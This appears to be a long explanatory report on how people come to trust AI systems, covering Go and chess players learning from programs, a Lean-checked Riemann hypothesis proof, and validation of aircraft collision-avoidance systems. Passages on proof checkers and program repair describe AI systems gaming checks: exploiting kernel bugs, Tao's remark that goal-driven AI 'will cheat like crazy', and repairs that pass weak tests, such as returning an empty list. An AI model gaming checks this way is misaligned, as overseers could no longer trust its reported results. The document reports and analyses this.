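Predicting strangers' dates takes a few minutes, and participants do not have to live with the results. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts, including truck drivers, who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They pointed out its faults clearly but had come to trust it. This suggests that long experience can build trust in a system that people know to be imperfect.

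Besides good plans, they wanted the system to stay the same for long enough to learn how it behaved. Its inconsistencies and its developers' frequent efforts to improve it disrupted their trust by making the system harder to control, see into and understand. This makes it hard for experience to replace understanding, because experience is always of a particular version. Suppose a planner has learned that a program allows too little time for loading, so she adds ten minutes to every stop. If the developers correct the fault without telling her, her trucks will stand idle, and she may well conclude that the program has become worse.

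The experts also sometimes overrode the system's decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, even when those decisions were correct. For instance, a program that minimises distance might give the same driver the late round every night. Most experiments would count a planner who changes that plan as under-relying on the machine, although the program's score may be what needs changing, as in Guckert and colleagues' delivery example. A longer record of efficient plans would not answer her objection, because she does not doubt that the plan is efficient.

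Interviews are a good way to find reasons of this kind, which short experiments with strangers would miss. They cannot show how much each problem reduced trust, or whether the experts trusted the system as much as it deserved. People who gave up on a system early are also less likely to appear in a study of long-term users.

### How a machine's strategy can spread

People who work with a system for long enough may also start to solve problems its way, in which case its method is no longer unfamiliar. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to change how people solve problems in the long run:

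- The strategy is non-trivial, so people rarely discover it themselves.
- People can learn it and pass it on.
- It has a clear advantage that people can recognise.

They tested this with a game in which 1,155 people chose ten moves through a network of points joined by links. Each link took away up to 50 points or added up to 400. The researchers designed the networks so that players could reach the most valuable links only by first accepting losses. People tend to avoid losses and take immediate gains, so the best strategy went against their habits. A learning program found it within a few minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, whereas people got through six in the same time.

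The researchers then imitated the way a culture hands down skills. They formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. All other players were human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried the network themselves. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones.

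In the all-human populations, one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of these 15 populations, although the machines had been present only in the first. In the other six, some people learned it, but it later died out.

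In the populations that began with machines, between 30% and 50% of people in each later generation mentioned deliberately accepting losses in written descriptions of their approach. They knew that nobody in the next generation would read these descriptions. Many had evidently understood the strategy and were not just repeating moves, which would have been little use because every network was different.

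The benefit faded over time. The second generation outscored its all-human counterpart by about 405 points, and the last by about 229. In the researchers' computer simulation, machines had a lasting effect when learners copied the best performer, but not when they copied someone at random. A visible record of success therefore mattered, because it gave people a reason to copy moves that at first looked like mistakes.

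The experiment is strong evidence that people can adopt a counterintuitive method and keep using it after the machine is gone. But that method, accepting early losses to reach bigger rewards later, can be stated in one sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with the method of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes far better than people can but has not given biologists a new intuition for the task. In their view, people have so far been unable to learn AlphaFold's method.

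### Teaching grandmasters

Chess is a harder test, because the best players already know many strategies and have strong opinions about them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that accompanied particular plans, and kept only those that another program could learn from examples and that contained something missing from human games. They called these patterns concepts and chose positions in which each one mattered.

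The grandmasters first looked for the best move in a set of positions without help. They then saw AlphaZero's choice for each position and the main lines of play it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct on new positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
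| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. In one of the first positions, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, which looks more efficient. But the pawn's advance weakens the enemy king's shelter, and in one line of play this makes it worthwhile to give up the queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. This player had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for that concept, but found two of the four in the final set.

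Players did not adopt another concept, which was to gain space while a pawn behind without hurrying to win the pawn back. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the early positions but rejected it in a later one, because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material. Several players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final positions but chose another, because they did not trust the unfamiliar idea enough to play it.

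The numbers are small, and the study had no comparison group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The later positions may also have been easier. AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to guess what it would do. Even so, experts with firm habits seem to have picked up some unfamiliar ideas from a few examples. They needed no explanation in words, although the calculated lines showed them what each move was for.

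### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for much longer. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol with moves that professionals found strange. At first, players could see only the moves. From October 2017 they could also use Leela Zero, a free program that showed its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each one, and how it predicted play would continue.

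Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this gap to find out what players had learned from. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020 and compared each with the move Leela Zero would have made. On average, the professional's move gave a chance of winning 3.5 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's. The difference barely shrank after AlphaGo's victory but fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, mainly in each player's first 50 moves.

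Other things could have changed over those years, so the researchers also compared players who had access to the programs with men who lost it for 18 to 24 months during South Korea's compulsory military service. Only the players with access improved after the programs began to show their working.

The researchers describe this as learning from the AI's reasoning, but Leela Zero also gave players abundant feedback. It could evaluate any position, so a player could see at once how much a move had hurt her chances. Its evaluations did not explain why in terms of the principles she had grown up with. AlphaGo's victories showed that its moves were good, but they gave players little help in finding good moves of their own.

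A larger analysis suggests that professional Go players did more than memorise answers. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to score 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. Quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose substantially after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' scale, but afterwards they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

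The players had apparently learned something general from the programs, not just memorised their moves. Memorisation would have improved only the moves that matched the programs' choices, but quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose, too, in replies to opponents who had departed from the program's line, and in later stages of the game, when almost every position is new.

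AlphaGo may not be the only reason professionals' style of play changed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Strong players used to settle local fights early, which keeps this dependence low, while the best programs leave more of them open. Dependence began to rise around 2008, when programs weaker than AlphaGo were already improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level. Professionals have adopted part of the programs' style, but they still make more errors as open fights accumulate, whereas the programs' error rates seem to remain low.

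Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo and copy the moves these suggest. Even top players do not understand all of the programs' moves, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by a forum user called towforce (2026). They can still use a move because they can test it in thousands of positions, and a mistake loses them a game at most. Even this much testing has limits, since KataGo's record did not reveal its blind spot for encircled groups.

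### Where experience misleads

Go and chess players have an unusual advantage because they can have programs evaluate their moves immediately and can practise as often as they like. Many professionals seldom find out whether the advice they received was good. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that doctors often never learn whether their diagnoses were right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment performs. Feedback can also be one-sided. An intensive-care doctor who rejects a program's dose sees how the patient responds to her own, but never learns how the patient would have responded to the program's.

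Experience of good results is the poorest substitute for understanding where serious failures are rare, which is also where they tend to matter most. Suppose an air traffic controller accepts 200 advisories from a system whose advice is dangerous one time in 1,000. She has an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. With a system ten times safer, the chance would be 98%, so her experience will usually be the same with either. Telling the two systems apart takes far more advisories than one person is likely to see.

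The timing of failures can distort what people learn about a system. Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines the study of long-term users in logistics with experiments on repeated legal decisions and on delivery planning over two weeks. Kahr found that some initial experiences anchored people's behaviour, so that for a while they relied on a system too much or too little. If an unfamiliar system makes an early mistake, people may therefore stop relying on it before they see how well it can perform.

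A single bad result can have a similar effect later. In the speed-dating experiments, people who followed the program and did worse than their own first estimate would have done gave its advice less weight on the next couple and made larger errors. The program was still more accurate than they were on average, so they had reacted too strongly to one result.

Long use can instead make people too forgiving. Kahr found that people became more tolerant of a system's errors as they grew familiar with it. That allows trust to recover after a failure, but she warns that the recovery may not always be appropriate. Zhang, in a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, found that people were particularly prone to over-rely on AI after using it repeatedly and when decisions were difficult. Common kinds of explanation did not effectively reduce this over-reliance. The experiments used simple tasks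 and lay users, so they cannot show how quickly a trained operator would stop checking, but they suggest that a good record can make people less likely to notice when the system starts making mistakes.

People may also rely less on a system as they use it, even when it makes no mistakes. Wolczynski and colleagues gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound, and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, though the decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some decisions. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgment. If they are right, a system with an unfamiliar method could tire experts sooner, because its advice would conflict with their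 judgment more often, but the experiment did not vary the method.

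## Can people accept a checked answer when nobody understands how it was reached?

Good results are a slow way to learn about a system and a poor guide to its rare failures. But a computer can check some answers completely, regardless of how they were found. The clearest recent case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, far too many for any person to read.

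Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers become rarer further along the number line, in 1859. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula for estimating them gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to (1,000 in this case). Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is one half.

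*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's own four-page account. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond him, suggesting, among other things, how long a crucial chain of mathematical transformations should be. Alpöge admitted he had not mastered the parts Claude worked out. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later wrote that the code was "full of garbage" but compiled, and that a widely reported figure of 250,000 pages for a readable version had been a joke.

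Anyone can inspect a single step of the method in its code, but nobody, including the man who released it, can yet follow the argument as a whole.

### How a proof checker works

Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. It builds on Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

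For example, suppose someone uses the software to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The library defines a number as even if it is twice some whole number, so for two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, the proof must give a whole number whose double is their sum. It gives *k* + *m* and cites the rule that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). The checker confirms that the rule is already in the library, that the proof applies it correctly, and that the result matches the definition. If the proof had used *k* × *m* instead, the checker would have rejected it.

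The proof is equally valid whether its author thought of *k* + *m* through insight, found it in a textbook or reached it after a million random guesses. A mathematician can therefore check and accept a proof Claude finds without knowing how Claude searches for proofs.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean has two parts. A large outer part translates what a person or an AI has written into very basic logical steps, and a small inner part, called the kernel, checks each step. The kernel should reject any bad proof that a fault in the outer part produces, so people have to trust only the kernel. It is short enough for specialists to study closely and for others to rewrite from scratch.

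### Bugs in the checker

Kernels can have faults too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI help of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted the proof, although it was invalid. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. Three days later another user reduced the exploit to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

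The main defence against bugs that let false proofs through is to use independent proof checkers, or kernels. Suppose two checkers each have a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that lets a particular false proof through. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both accept the proof is one in a million. If the second checker was adapted from the first, the chance may still be close to one in 1,000. According to Lean's own description of the checker lean4lean, it derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Counting checkers can therefore exaggerate how much protection they give.

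Even checkers with unrelated flaws protect less well against a proof that somebody has built to deceive them. Lean's reference manual notes that nanoda, an external checker, did not have the July bug. But nanoda had a different bug at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. An AI model that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a weakness that years of ordinary use never revealed, as the program trained to beat KataGo did. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve" it.

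The checks on Alpöge's proof were correspondingly thorough. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without errors, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and did not assume what it was meant to prove. The proof checker Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three.

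On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. This is better evidence than the absence of known bugs, since the July bug had also gone unnoticed until somebody exploited it. Sutherland put the chance of a problem at about zero, and the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem.

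### Proving the right statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily this can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers solve *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A version written in Lean using its natural numbers looks right and compiles, but it is false because those numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

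A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it impossible to prove, because the proof would go through without exposing the mistake. Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that this happened in about 38 of 290 cases. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

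For the Riemann hypothesis this step was unusually easy. Loeffler and Stoll had already added a short formal statement of it to Mathlib, along with a definition of the zeta function, work they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They had also proved familiar facts about the function, such as its value of π²/6 at 2, and a faulty definition would probably not have satisfied those facts. Experts had examined the statement before Alpöge produced his proof, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in the library.

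Other theorems are harder to state. The company Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most intricate groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since the theorem is so delicate that a wrong definition would usually make it false, but it means people have to rely on the proof for their confidence in the statement.

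### Sure that it is true, unsure why

James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, told the New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, while others were still checking the code. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the report, in which his one reservation was that people should make sure a Lean proof proves what they want it to. He was less satisfied with what the proof offered. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said, according to the Hindustan Times.

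Tao's response was similar. He appreciated the progress but said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing mathematically from it, and he compared the work to strip-mining a landscape (The New Indian Express). Buzzard, whose blog post had supplied the four tests that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied, commented that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*), though none of the three disputed the result.

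Mathematicians were disappointed partly because almost none of them had doubted the hypothesis, so they had hoped mostly for new ideas to use elsewhere. The proof still has practical value because many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and that condition can now be dropped. Mathematicians don't need to understand the proof to use these results, just as an engineer can use a theorem without reading its proof.

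Some mathematicians objected to the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The Association for Human Mathematics went further in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), arguing that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". It issued the statement shortly before the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their results. Human checking does not provide full certainty. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to great applause in 1993, but a referee then found a serious flaw that took him a year to repair.

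The association's other complaints have little to do with logic. It objected that nobody could take responsibility for the document and that AI companies were gaining control of research. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had noticed similar concerns after OpenAI announced a Lean-checked result on fluid flow in September. He told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that mathematicians asked fair questions about bugs, but that the crisis of confidence was more ethical and concerned matters such as the companies' use of data. In Lee and See's terms, these mathematicians distrust the purpose behind the system, which more checking of its proofs would not address.

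Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, saying he had found the proof and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin. Reporters chose whom to quote, so we can't infer from these reactions how mathematicians in general are divided. But the reactions show that experts can be almost certain of an answer and still find it unsatisfying, and a single question about trust would not capture that difference.

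Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

### Earlier proofs by computer

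Mathematicians took much longer to accept the first famous proof that relied on a computer. It proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a large number of special cases and wrote programs to verify them. Live Science reports that confidence in the proof grew gradually and became almost universal after other mathematicians produced a simpler version, which still needed a computer. By 2005 proof-checking software had confirmed the theorem.

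The difference in speed makes sense because different parts of the two proofs were opaque. Mathematicians could follow Appel and Haken's strategy, which was to show that every map must contain at least one of a set of special cases, and that none of those cases can appear in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. But they could not confirm by hand that the computer had handled each case correctly, and its programs were written for that one job. Nobody yet understands the strategy behind the Riemann hypothesis proof, but the checking is much better. Mathematicians were apparently more willing to believe an argument they didn't understand if a well-tested program had checked it than to believe one they could follow that relied on an unproven program.

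In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after four years twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka. Maynard immediately gave almost the same figure for the Riemann proof. Hales was dissatisfied with 99% and set out to have a computer check every step, which took until 2014 and about 20 years of human labour. AI has since made this much faster. In 2026, Anthropic produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

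### Programs that passed their tests

Most machine answers get a much weaker check than this. Programmers usually test software by running it on selected inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible input pairs, so a million tests leave almost all of them untried.

Early programs for repairing software automatically showed that a wrong answer can pass a check. GenProg, from around 2009, worked somewhat like Guckert and colleagues' delivery planner. It deleted, copied and swapped lines in a faulty program at random, and kept the versions that passed more tests. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that GenProg once had to repair a program for sorting lists. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because the tests checked only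 that the output was in order.

In 2015 Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the repairs that GenProg's developers had reported for 55 bugs, and found that GenProg had correctly fixed only two. Many of the repairs failed the tests, but had been accepted because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. Most of the repairs just removed a feature. The researchers then wrote a program that could only remove features, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as GenProg.

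Today's language models write far better code, but passing a test still shows only that the code works in the cases tested. In 2025 Yu, Zhu and colleagues added stronger tests to SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, and found 345 AI-written repairs that were wrong even though they had passed the original tests. Like the X-ray classifiers' answers, these repairs looked like ordinary successes, so nobody could have spotted them by asking whether the method was unfamiliar.

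In 2026 complete proofs are becoming a realistic alternative for some code. De Moura recalls that at Microsoft, proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. If AI can write the proofs, that cost should fall. But a proof about software also covers only the properties somebody has stated. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program has run correctly. The system's makers had announced a project to verify all its core components in Lean. The project established strong security properties, but only for parts of the system.

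Stating what software should do is often the hardest part of checking it. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but a delivery program should respect opening hours, treat drivers fairly and cope with closed roads, and its designers may not think of every requirement. Researchers have proved some precise properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an X-ray show pneumonia.

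### Does a reliable process justify belief?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be justified in believing an answer without understanding how it was reached. According to reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, for instance, even if they know nothing about the retina.

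In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this idea to scientific computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. They argued that a scientist may believe a simulation's results if she has good evidence that the process is reliable, and called this view computational reliabilism. The evidence can come from testing the program against mathematics and measurements, from checking that its results survive small changes in the assumptions, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement. Durán later defended the use of opaque medical AI on similar grounds.

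The Riemann proof fits this view well, provided the process being judged includes the checking. Claude can propose thousands of faulty arguments on the way to a good one, so its suggestions alone would be a poor basis for belief. They become an excellent basis when several sound checkers accept them and experts have vetted the statement being proved. Critics of reliabilism call the difficulty of choosing the relevant process the generality problem. The process that produced a belief can be described more or less broadly, each description can give a different reliability, and the theory doesn't specify which one counts.

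A second objection is that someone has to establish that the process is reliable, and can't do so by appealing to the process itself. Thomas Tymoczko raised this worry about the four-colour theorem in 1979. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the normal way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to show anyone. Simon has always been right, so his colleagues accept these results on his word. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was much the same, and that it brought a kind of experimental evidence into mathematics.

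The comparison works less well for Lean. Simon's colleagues had only his record, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can run Alpöge's proof through a checker of their own. People also understand the rules of logic that a kernel applies, which gives them a reason to trust the checker besides its past successes. Trust in the result therefore still depends partly on human understanding, but of the checker and the statement rather than the proof. This means the case supports computational reliabilism less than it first appears to, since that view is meant to cover completely opaque processes.

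The hardest objection for opaque systems in general is that reliability may not carry over to new conditions. Zech and colleagues' X-ray network, for example, did worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on. A doctor in Indiana who relied on its results from those hospitals would have had evidence of its reliability only for patients there. Defenders of computational reliabilism can reply that reliability is always relative to a set of conditions, and that this is why their list includes testing under changed assumptions. The reply is fair, but such testing requires someone to know which changes matter, and people are especially poorly placed to guess that when the method is unfamiliar.

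Proof checkers can also fail on unusual inputs. The Lean kernel had an excellent record until somebody gave it a rare kind of definition that it handled badly. But its developers could find the faulty rule, correct it, and say exactly which proofs it might have affected. Developers can seldom do this when a neural network fails in a new hospital.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object on other grounds. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so code that gives nobody any insight does not qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since refusing to call the code a proof gives no reason to doubt that the zeros lie where Riemann thought. But they identify something that reliabilism leaves out. A reliable process can justify believing a result, but it doesn't help a mathematician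 adapt the argument to her own problem. An air traffic controller may not need that kind of help if she only has to know that two aircraft will stay apart, but she would need it if the situation changed and she had to alter the plan herself.

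## What validation is needed before safety-relevant use?

Before an AI air traffic adviser goes into service, somebody has to validate it by gathering evidence that it does what its intended use requires, in the conditions of that use. A proof checker, which can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms, isn't enough because whether a turn will keep two aircraft apart also depends on the wind, the pilots and the radar.

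### Why acceptance is not evidence of safety

Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish "hard" assurances, the structured evidence engineers use to certify a system, from "soft" assurances, which are meant to affect how much users trust it. Controllers' acceptance of advice belongs with the soft kind. They accepted more advice when it copied their own habits and when traffic was heavy, but neither condition makes the advice safer.

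Rare failures also barely affect an acceptance rate. Suppose controllers accept 90% of a tool's safe advisories, and one advisory in 10,000 is dangerous. They would accept 89.991% of all advisories if they refused every dangerous one, and 90.001% if they followed every dangerous one. That difference is too small for any practical trial to detect, even though following a dangerous advisory could cause a collision.

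Validation still has to cover what people do with advice as well as whether the advice is right, because good advice cannot help if nobody follows it. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their onboard collision avoidance system advised them to climb. The other crew followed their own system's advice to descend. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

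### How much failure-free testing is enough?

The most direct evidence is a count of failures in tests. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases and the tests are independent, its chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

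When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For example, after 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The system may never fail, but one that failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need over 50% more tests in total to support the same claim.

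The same reasoning applies to hours of use. By convention, a failure that would destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Setting 3/*T* equal to one in a billion gives *T* = 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate this level of reliability. Even less demanding targets require a lot of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers.

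Other evidence can make a run of tests without failures more convincing. Suppose engineers have analysed a system and think there is a 10% chance that it has a fault that makes it fail in one case in 1,000. A system with that fault has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If the system passes, the chance that it has the fault falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If the engineers had started at 50%, the chance would still be nearly 5%.

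Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of running another 1,000 without a failure. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof, the record of a similar system or an understanding of how this one works. An unfamiliar method makes that understanding harder to get, because engineers have less idea which faults to expect.

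The rule of three also assumes that the tests represent real use, which they did not for the X-ray networks that failed in new hospitals. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests, which puts the bound at one failure in 1,000, but 2% of the cases in real use are of a kind that the tests left out. The system could fail in all of those, so the true bound is about 2.1%, or 21 times as high. The tests must also be independent. Conflicts from a single month of traffic share weather and routes, so 3,000 of them provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

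Changing the software also weakens the result. Strictly, the count goes back to zero, because nobody has tested the new version. If a developer edits one rule in a conventional program, engineers can sometimes show which behaviour the change could affect and keep the evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so engineers can keep little of the earlier evidence.

### Advice worked out by a computer

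Collision avoidance between aircraft is a good example of what engineers can do when they can't simply test for long enough. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets dangerously close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a computer work out the advice, using a method that Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos described in 2012:

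1. Engineers divide possible encounters into a grid of situations, defined by such things as the difference in height, the climb rates, the time left before the aircraft meet and any advice already on display.
2. They give each outcome a cost. A near miss costs by far the most, an alert costs a little, and reversing earlier advice costs something extra.
3. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards second by second. For each situation, it calculates the average future cost of every possible instruction, allowing for the different ways the aircraft might move.
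4. It stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and gives the instruction with the lowest cost.

For example, if a near miss had a penalty of 1 and an alert had a penalty of 0.01, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the chance of a near miss by more than one percentage point. Nobody wrote a rule about when to climb, and a pilot would not reason this way. But the engineers chose the penalties, and they can look up any entry in the table.

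The developers of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, tested its table of advice on large numbers of simulated encounters generated from a statistical model of US radar recordings. If the advice kept aircraft apart but was needlessly disruptive, they changed the penalties and computed a new table, a process that Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson described in 2013. The FAA flew ACAS X that year, and NASA flew a version for unmanned aircraft in 2014. By the rule of three, a few hundred staged encounters provide almost no evidence about rare collisions, but flight tests do show whether real sensors, radios and aircraft behave as they do in the simulation.

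TCAS's designers wrongly assumed that a pilot would start to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at a set rate. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) of Lincoln Laboratory examined radar data from the Boston area and found that only 13% of pilots who received an instruction to climb responded this way. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the opposite way, some perhaps because they had seen the other aircraft and trusted their own judgement.

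The ACAS X model treats the pilot's response as uncertain, since she may respond at once, late or not at all. The computer searches for advice that works well on average across these possibilities. The designers needed a realistic estimate of what pilots would do, but they did not need every pilot to trust the system.

### Proving properties of a network

The ACAS X table that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. But a network only approximates the table, and it could give bad advice in a situation nobody has tested.

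Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore developed Reluplex, a program that proves properties of a network for whole ranges of inputs at once. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Once every unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network becomes a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

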